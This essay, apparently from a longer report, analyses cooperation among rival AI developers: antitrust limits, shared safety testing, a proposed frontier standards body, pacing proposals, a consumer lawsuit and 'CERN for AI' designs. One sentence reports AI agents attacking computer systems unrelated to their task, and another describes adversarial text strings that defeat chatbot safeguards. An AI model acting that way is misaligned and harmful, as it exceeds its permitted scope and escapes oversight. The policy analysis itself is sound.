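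The law's suspicion does harm in this example, but there is a good reason for it. If the testing would prevent only $200 million of harm, the same delay would leave society $200 million worse off, and the developers might like it just as much because it would spare them an expensive race. They would also know far more about the danger than a judge would. Carmakers who wanted to postpone pollution controls could likewise have said they needed more time for testing.

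The developers could reduce the problem by designing the safety tests together, having an independent laboratory run them, and publishing the results. Each would then decide for itself when to release. This arrangement is much easier to defend, and it might be enough if customers refused to buy untested models. But most of the harm in the example falls on other people, so customers might buy whichever model came out first, in which case the arrangement would fail.

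In that case the developers would need a government to require the delay. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, even if it would restrict competition. Officials could examine the evidence for the delay and end it when the tests were complete. The rule would also bind a third developer that had refused to join the agreement.

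## What rival AI developers share now

American carmakers in the 1950s shared patents and research, and the government alleged that they used the arrangement to hold one another back. Rival AI developers share much less technology, but some have also talked publicly about slowing down together. They cooperate in five ways.

| Form | What the companies share | What each keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
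| Information exchange | Warnings about threats and weaknesses | How it builds its models |
| Mutual testing | Access to finished models, and test results | Model weights and training methods |
| Common standards | Specifications and test procedures | Its products and research |
| Commercial ties | Money, computing power and sometimes rights to use models | Most research and business decisions |
| Agreements on pace | Promises about how fast to proceed, if any exist | All of its technology |

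The leading American AI developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. No two of them have announced that they are training a frontier model together, and plans for a single joint developer remain proposals.

### Warnings and mutual tests

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats from people who want to misuse them, and new capabilities that could endanger the public.

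Competitors have good reason to exchange warnings, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's, and sharing it does not help rivals build a better model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used openly available models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards. Many also worked on OpenAI's and Google's chatbots and, less often, on Anthropic's.

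A company risks more by reporting a dangerous new capability, because the report also reveals to rivals how far its research has got. Members are probably slowest to share this kind of information, but outsiders cannot check because they do not see what members exchange.

The Forum's founders also pooled a little money. In October 2023, they and several charities promised more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that training a single model, GPT-4, cost more than $100 million.

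Anthropic and OpenAI issued a warning on 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and the statement does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. Both companies said they would switch to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027.

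The companies made their discoveries separately and coordinated only the disclosure, so this is not an example of joint research. But coordination mattered, because if one company had published its method, the other would have gained nothing by keeping its own secret. The companies could agree easily because neither planned to sell its discovery.

In the summer of 2025, the same two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results that August.

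OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 did well. Each company designed its tests around problems it already knew about, so a competitor's tests could reveal problems it had missed.

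The companies had already released all these models, so neither had to reveal much. They also kept their commercial dispute separate from safety testing. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### Rivals as shareholders and suppliers

The companies' commercial ties are far larger than their joint safety work. The table lists the main arrangements between developers and cloud companies that also make their own AI models, as announced or reported by the end of 2025. Later investments have probably changed some of the figures.

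| Cloud company | Developer | Investment | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% of the company | OpenAI to buy $250 billion of services |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of services |
| Google | Anthropic | 14% of the company | Up to one million of Google's AI chips |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion | Anthropic's main cloud supplier |

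Google's 14% stake in Anthropic came with no voting rights and no board seat, according to court filings that The New York Times obtained in 2025. The stake still offsets part of what Google loses when customers move to Anthropic. If a customer worth $10 million a year in profit switches, Google recovers $1.4 million of that through the value of its shares. It also earns something if Anthropic serves the customer on Google's chips.

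Microsoft's deal with OpenAI comes closest to sharing frontier technology, because it gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. But this is a licence to use what OpenAI has built, and Microsoft also develops its own models. In a January 2025 report on such partnerships, FTC staff noted that these deals can give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff also worried that developers would find it hard to switch suppliers after committing to spend so much with one.

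The developers share chip suppliers too. Most buy from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and Google's. The chipmakers depend on ASML in a similar way, but Nvidia is less neutral than ASML because it invests in some of its customers and releases its own AI models. The developers did not set out to fund a common supplier, and they compete for Nvidia's chips.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

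AI companies already share some technical standards. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. OpenAI also supports Appia, a project to write specifications that outside assessors can use to check AI systems (OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). A standards body that tests frontier models would be much more ambitious than either.

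Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

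Hassabis wanted the new body to work roughly as follows:

1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
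4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The proposed watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary. Hassabis told Axios that most of its board should be independent and that he hoped it would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

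The heads of Microsoft and its AI division endorsed the idea, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman also welcomed it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within three days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount.

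The government's plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. 李, writing in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would take any further part.

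Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

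SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also define what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. According to 李, its planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that the center had the resources to do enough.

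Meta and many developers of open models are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority would become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would have little say in its rules. The worry is reasonable because whoever sets the capability threshold decides which competitors have to pay for tests and wait for results.

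The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they did not appear to have announced a launch, and they had not explained how SAFA would enforce its rules.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. Brokers who deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. A developer that disliked SAFA's verdict could presumably leave and release its model anyway.

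Government supervision also matters for antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stockbrokers fix commissions together because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising those rates. SAFA would have no such supervisor. Existing law limits damages for standards bodies, but only for those with open and balanced procedures, and the limit does not extend to their members.

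### The call for a slower pace

Standards can leave each company free to decide how fast to work. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should already be slowing down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

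Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

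Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown can hurt a leading company less than one trying to catch up, though this does not make Amodei wrong about the danger.

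On 29 September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They promised internal controls and independent audits, but the accord is only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could develop their own successors. He still opposed a pause because he thought authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

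### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs are AI users in California and Florida, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They seek triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct, on behalf of a class of customers.

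The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the sequence it alleges:

- On 12 September Amodei proposed coordination and said that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
- On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
- On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

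The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing what the companies agreed to do. A company may lawfully slow down by itself and say publicly that others should too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and ruled that similar behaviour by competitors was not enough. OpenAI's weeks of joint work are some evidence of contact. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes that work as an effort to create a standards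 body, which is not the same as a promise to delay products.

The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed. If a model arrives three months late, customers lose three months of its use, but proving that loss requires establishing when the model would otherwise have arrived. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

One passage in his essay could help the plaintiffs. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He was describing a real obstacle, but an illegal agreement between competitors would also remove the commercial penalty for being slower.

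The case was still at an early stage in December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on whether there was an agreement.

### Exemption or guidance

Lawyers were debating the problem before the lawsuit. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to keep the law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

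Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senators had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption was not law when the consumers sued, as they state in their complaint.

Opponents suspected the companies' motives. The Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging," or making it harder for newcomers to compete. The FTC chair also had doubts about an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. The antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted mostly preferred guidance from the agencies.

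Part of the disagreement is about what an antitrust exemption would cover. Warnings about attacks carry little legal risk, common safety tests carry a little more, and agreements on release dates or the speed of research carry by far the most. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress went further in 2015 and passed a temporary law that exempted such exchanges, so a narrow exemption for AI would have a precedent.

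An exemption limited to warnings and tests would therefore mostly protect conduct that is probably legal already. It could still be useful, since cautious lawyers may advise companies against conversations that a court would allow. An exemption that covered the pace of development would change the law much more, because it would let the companies decide together how much to compete.

Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. The White House's request that the companies agree on standards would not give them immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

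The companies reply that they are asking for more oversight of themselves. Amodei wants an agency that could block Anthropic's own models, and he says pacing does not mean halting technical progress. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. OpenAI said it would still cooperate on safety without an exemption.

These replies only partly answer the charge that the companies want rules that protect them from competitors. A startup with a weak model would escape the tests, but it would have to take them once its model was good enough to threaten the leaders. Large companies can also afford compliance staff more easily. But a model is not safer just because a small company built it, so any effective rule would have to cover newcomers at the frontier. The companies' case would be stronger if someone else set the threshold and decided when to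 slow down.

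## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want common safety tests, but each trains its own models. Some researchers and officials want rivals to build advanced AI together instead. They often call this a "CERN for AI," after the physics laboratory, though they mean quite different things by the term.

### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an online essay with discussion. It found four main meanings:

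- A public research laboratory that offers an alternative to commercial developers. According to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, this network of European AI researchers has wanted publicly owned infrastructure of this kind since 2018.
- An international institute for safety research and testing. Chatham House, a British think tank, has asked whether countries could work on AI's risks there in "an environment of depoliticized cooperation."
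- Shared European computing capacity, which companies and scientists would use for their own projects.
- One project that builds the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a single facility that would take over the largest training runs, with a separate agency to monitor how members use computing power.

These proposals would affect competition very differently. A safety institute or a shared data centre would leave developers competing as before, and a public laboratory working at the frontier would add another competitor. Only the single builder could end the race, and it also least resembles CERN, which publishes its results.

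### Three designs

The most detailed proposals differ mainly in who would be in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a public-private partnership led by the United States. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, presents a design for a European institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint company formed by countries outside the two leading powers.

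| | US-led partnership | European institution | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain |
| Funding | Governments, technology companies and investors, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly public | Existing national AI projects, plus state investment and advance orders |
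| Control | The US government, after consulting the others | A board of national representatives | Commercial managers, in a structure still to be chosen |
| Results | Remote access for members, or model weights under licence | Free release, licences or remote access, depending on the danger | A shared base model, which each country adapts and owns |
| Existing companies | Partners at first, absorbed later | Funders, advisers and licensees | National members, alongside public laboratories |

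Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with money from its allies, is a better precedent than CERN. He would exclude China because the risk of espionage is too great. The partners would start with one computing cluster and one model, then decide whether to pay for a larger one. The clusters would be in the United States, where its security agencies would protect them.

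Chipmakers would sell their newest AI chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and companies would get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models, but it could hardly compete at the frontier with older chips, so governments would not have to ban private frontier development.

Allies would have no vote, but they could leave and withhold what the project needs, such as Dutch lithography machines. This threat may be weak because, as Belfield concedes, the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. He ranks the partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says he does not mean to settle the debate.

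CFG's institution would run its sensitive research at a central site and coordinate the rest at laboratories across Europe, without absorbing any other organisation. It would publish its less dangerous models, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, selling only remote access. Companies that paid for a research programme could receive part of the rights to its results. The board could expel a country for reasons such as passing on technology without permission, a power that ITER's members lack.

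The budget comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. About €25 billion of it would go to data centres. AI chips last about four years. Even if only half of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them would cost about €3 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual income from its members. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that the institution would need long-term funding but have not identified any.

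In the "Airbus for AI," members would share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Each country's company or laboratory would then adapt the model to local languages and run it, much as national airlines operate aircraft they did not build. Tan and colleagues reject dividing the work by permanent national quotas, which contributed to the failure of the joint European fighter. They also want a plan for closing the joint company if it fails.

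The joint project would begin with ten people from two laboratories, who would spend three months and about $150,000 of computing on a first product. This could show whether the laboratories work well together, but it would reveal little about whether they could build a leading model, which Tan and colleagues expect to cost $2 billion, about 13,000 times as much.

The comparison with Airbus is also weaker than it looks. Its founders had no successful large airliner to protect, whereas Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, two likely members of a joint AI project, already sell AI models. But Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of even the French market in 2025, so the company may have less to lose than Dassault did with its fighter.

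*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a related plan. Similar countries would concentrate on reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes, and on research that does not depend on matching the leaders' scale. That would be cheaper, but members might end up with a good specialist supplier instead of a frontier developer.

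### Choices that proposals leave open

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks "CERN for AI" is too vague to judge until its supporters make several choices. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says they must settle the project's goals, who its members are and what they get for joining, its legal status, how it makes decisions, and who may sell its results. Founders must also decide whether to start afresh or build on existing companies, whether to replace other frontier work or run alongside it, and in what order to proceed.

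Belfield's partnership would eventually replace most other frontier work in its member countries, while the European institution and the "Airbus for AI" would compete with that work. Brundage cares most about the order in which members cooperate. He wants them to work together first on chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from, then pool safety research and agree on how much risk to accept, and only then combine their best methods for making models more capable. If they combined those methods first, a single theft could give an outsider all of them.

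One company might start by contributing 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed. This would spare each company from taking a large risk alone, but would also give them all many chances to stop.

Brundage deliberately leaves open how members would make money from the results. This is a serious gap, because Celera and the public genome laboratories could not agree on this point.

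### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

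OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The charter does not specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether the other project was safe enough. Suppose OpenAI put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 55% and its own at 60%. The rival would pass the threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it was ahead and owed no help. "Assisting" might mean lending a few safety researchers or handing over model weights and data centres. OpenAI now also has investors and customers whose contracts could limit what it gave away. Two leading developers that combined their work would also need to comply with antitrust law.

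OpenAI still had the charter on its website in 2025, but it does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. The promise probably has little practical force today, because it is a public statement of principle with no named partner that could enforce it, and OpenAI can easily conclude that no rival qualifies. The clause is still unusual because it commits a leading developer to stop competing when winning would be most valuable.

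### Would a single builder be safer?

Supporters of a single joint project argue that racing makes developers cut safety work, that pooling their efforts would end the race, and that members could govern the result.

The first claim is plausible, since a developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to its competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the same danger between countries, where trying to reach AGI first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices." Brundage adds that competition spreads expertise across companies, so the best security engineer may not work for the company with the most dangerous model. Customers reward reliability, which gives companies some reason to test carefully, but customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers.

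However, the danger of racing is also a reason to regulate developers while keeping them separate. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race with China. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* recommends an international treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In this view, the main obstacle to safety is weak enforcement, which more research would not fix, and merging the leading companies would be far harder than creating a new agency.

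Pooling would also do little to end the race if outsiders kept competing. According to the discussion of that essay, a new European laboratory would probably be two or three generations behind, and the leaders would have no reason to slow down for it. An American-led project would leave out China, which might respond by speeding up.

Brundage replies that a pooled project could gain a large enough lead to take its time. For example, suppose three partners each have 20% of the world's AI computing power and an outsider has 15%. Suppose also that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year, and that everyone learns the better methods at once. Each partner working separately would be about three months ahead of the outsider, while the three with their computing combined would be about 15 months ahead.

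That is enough time for a lot of testing, if the partners are willing to use it that way. The lead also shrinks when progress speeds up. If the computing needed fell by 90% a year, the same partners would be only about seven months ahead. They would lose this lead if the outsider stole their model, which is why Brundage puts security first. He hopes that China would eventually join. Belfield expects China to stay outside, but thinks an allied project could reassure it by sharing test results and allowing inspections. He also thinks that involving allies would make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret.

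The third claim is the hardest to defend. By Belfield's count, his plan could reduce Western frontier projects from about four to one. Whoever controlled that project would have enormous power, and the project's mistakes would be harder to catch. Separate teams can check each other's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 and CERN's two detector teams do. A single builder that chose the wrong training method might have no independent model to compare with its own.

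Belfield answers that a few large companies already hold most of this power, and that several governments would debate a joint project more openly than one government would debate its own. But his design leaves final decisions to the US government, so the allies would be a fairly weak check. Brundage would let one organisation house the technology while many people decided how to use it. He suggests public input on how models behave, wider approval for the riskiest decisions, and having randomly chosen citizens make some of them. The companies would also test one another's models before merging their work.

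These are reasonable ideas, but nobody has worked out how they would function under pressure. Brundage says he is unsure what to do about military uses and admits that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy. CFG's design is more specific. Its board would appoint and replace the director, votes would depend partly on each country's contribution, and two panels of independent experts would report to the board. But the project's founders would still have to negotiate the size of the majority required for major decisions. A project that could outpace every competitor would need to settle such questions before it began, because its members might not be able to restrain it afterwards.

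### What governments have funded

By late 2026, no group of governments appeared to have funded a joint project to build the most capable AI models. The European Commission has compared more modest plans to CERN.

The largest is InvestAI, which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in February 2025. According to Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025), it was to receive €20 billion of EU funding as part of a €200 billion investment, most of which would have to come from industry and other sources. The €20 billion was meant for very large data centres where European companies and researchers could train their own models. CFG's Max Reddel called the amount "very promising" but asked where the centres would be and who would run them. CFG wants a similar sum for data centres, €25 billion, but its plan also includes joint research teams to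 use them, which InvestAI does not.

The other is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a pilot that the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million from its Horizon Europe research programme. RAISE connects existing institutes and mainly helps scientists use AI in fields such as climate and materials research. Science|Business reported that CLAIRE and a robotics association had asked for €100 billion over six years, but that a Commission source thought a pilot more plausible, with a possible expansion from 2028. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wanted RAISE to have a central site with its own researchers and concentrated computing power. The pilot's budget is about 0.3% of what CFG's full institution would cost.

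In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE) lists what the Commission's plans would need to deserve the name. The list includes a founding treaty, independence from the Commission, and purely public funding that is secure for decades.

OpenEuroLLM is a joint European project that trains language models. It started in 2025 and includes about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget of €37.4 million is around 2% of what Tan and colleagues expect one leading model to cost.

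## Which conditions made sharing possible, and which hold for advanced AI

Joint development of frontier AI is still a proposal, but rivals in other industries have often worked together. Comparing those cases gives a rough idea of which conditions made this possible and which of them hold for AI developers.

### Nine cases and eight conditions

Eight conditions recur in the cases:

- The work cost more than any one member could or would pay.
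- It was far from what the members sold.
- The members faced a common outside threat.
- A government or charity paid part of the cost or brought the members together.
- They could divide the work and check one another's results.
- Each member could protect the secrets it cared about most.
- The law allowed the arrangement.
- The members had enough time, so the results would still be useful when they arrived.

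| Case | Cost beyond one member | Far from products | Outside threat | Public money or convener | Separable, checkable work | Secrets protected | Legal permission | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, after 1989 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV lithography | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airbus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
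| CFM International | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few secrets | Yes | Yes |
| ITER | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Drug research alliances | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carmakers' pollution research | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

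These ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be different. For example, the Human Genome Project gets only "partly" for cost because Celera paid for its own draft, but Celera also used the public data.

An outside threat seems to be the least necessary condition, since the chipmakers behind EUV and the members of ITER faced little or none. High cost also matters less than one might expect. Any founding company in the SNP Consortium could have paid much more than its share, but none had much reason to pay for the whole map, because a free map would help all of them.

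Airbus and CFM succeeded even though their members were developing products for sale. That made sharing harder, but Airbus's founders had no successful large airliner to protect, and at CFM, GE kept the core of its engine in a locked room. The carmakers' example is a warning that companies able to share research may also be able to hold it back.

All nine groups had enough time, so the table cannot show what happens without it.

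### Failures that met most of the conditions

The joint European fighter project met almost all of these conditions. The fighter would have cost up to €100 billion, governments were paying, the law was no obstacle, and the partners had about two decades to develop it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given them a common threat. The project still failed, largely because Dassault did not want to teach Airbus how to design a fighter.

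Under SEMATECH's first plan, members faced a common threat and had Pentagon money and legal protection, but they still told their engineers to keep quiet. US Memories involved many of the same companies and faced the same threat, but its partners would have had to promise to buy its chips. High costs, fear and public money can get rivals to negotiate, but they don't make a company share knowledge that its profits depend on.

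Two other failures point to conditions missing from the table. The Superconducting Super Collider was expensive, far from any product and involved few secrets, but it gave foreign partners little control. Celera and the public genome laboratories could easily check each other's work, but they could not agree on who would sell the result. A joint AI project would have to settle how much control each partner gets and who sells the result.

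Nine cases are far too few to separate the effects of eight conditions. Even if each condition is rated only yes or no, eight conditions can combine in 256 ways. The conditions also tend to occur together, because governments mostly fund work that is expensive and far from commercial use.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Airbus and CERN are famous because they lasted, while most negotiations that went nowhere left few records. Snecma's failed talks with Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney are on record mainly because Snecma later succeeded with GE. It is also easy to find favourable conditions in a venture known to have worked.

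### What 145 Japanese consortia show

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) avoids some of these problems by using a larger sample. It covers research consortia that Japan's government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, with a nearly complete list from the ministries and usable data on about 145 of them.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured each consortium's success by its members' patents. Japanese patent officials identified the types of patent closest to each consortium's goals. The researchers then counted members' patents of those types before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies that had not joined. To check quality, they also counted patents in the United States, where Japanese companies usually applied only for their most promising ideas.

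To estimate how much members could learn from one another, the researchers measured how similar the companies' patents were, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one company has 30 laser patents and 40 chip patents, and another has 40 and 30, their similarity is 0.96. If the other company has only laser patents, their similarity is 0.6. The researchers measured rivalry by the share of a company's product markets in which another member also competed.

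Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technology. In the strictest test, which controlled for lasting differences between companies and between consortia, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with about 11% more patents. The same increase in product rivalry was associated with about 5% fewer, but this result was not statistically significant. Rivalry was clearly associated with worse results in some looser tests, so the evidence that consortia do worse when their members compete closely is suggestive but weaker.

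Consortia also did better when their research was more basic, according to a survey of the companies' research managers. Running a consortium centrally made no clear difference. Neither did spending more money on it, though errors in the budget figures could have hidden an effect.

The overall benefit was modest. Joining a consortium raised patenting by about 5% in the comparison that best allowed for differences between companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998) had earlier found that companies that joined often spent more on research. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, probably spent somewhat less.

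The companies also seem to have held back some of their work. Until 1990, patents that came directly from consortium research usually belonged to the consortium. Members' lead in patenting shrank around the time most projects were ending and then grew again, which suggests that they waited until they could own the patents themselves. But they may simply have needed time to build on what they had learned. In interviews, companies said they often ran their own parallel programmes when a technology looked profitable.

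These results suggest that a consortium of leading AI developers would benefit from their very similar technology but suffer because they sell very similar products. But the Japanese government generally chose companies with complementary skills, and many were not direct rivals. On average, a member faced another member in only 17% of its product markets. The study therefore provides little evidence about a consortium of companies that compete for nearly all their customers.

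### AI developers can still pay alone

Training frontier models is extremely expensive, but the leading developers have paid for it without pooling their funds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

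Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, roughly what ITER's seven members are spending on their reactor over decades, measured at American prices.

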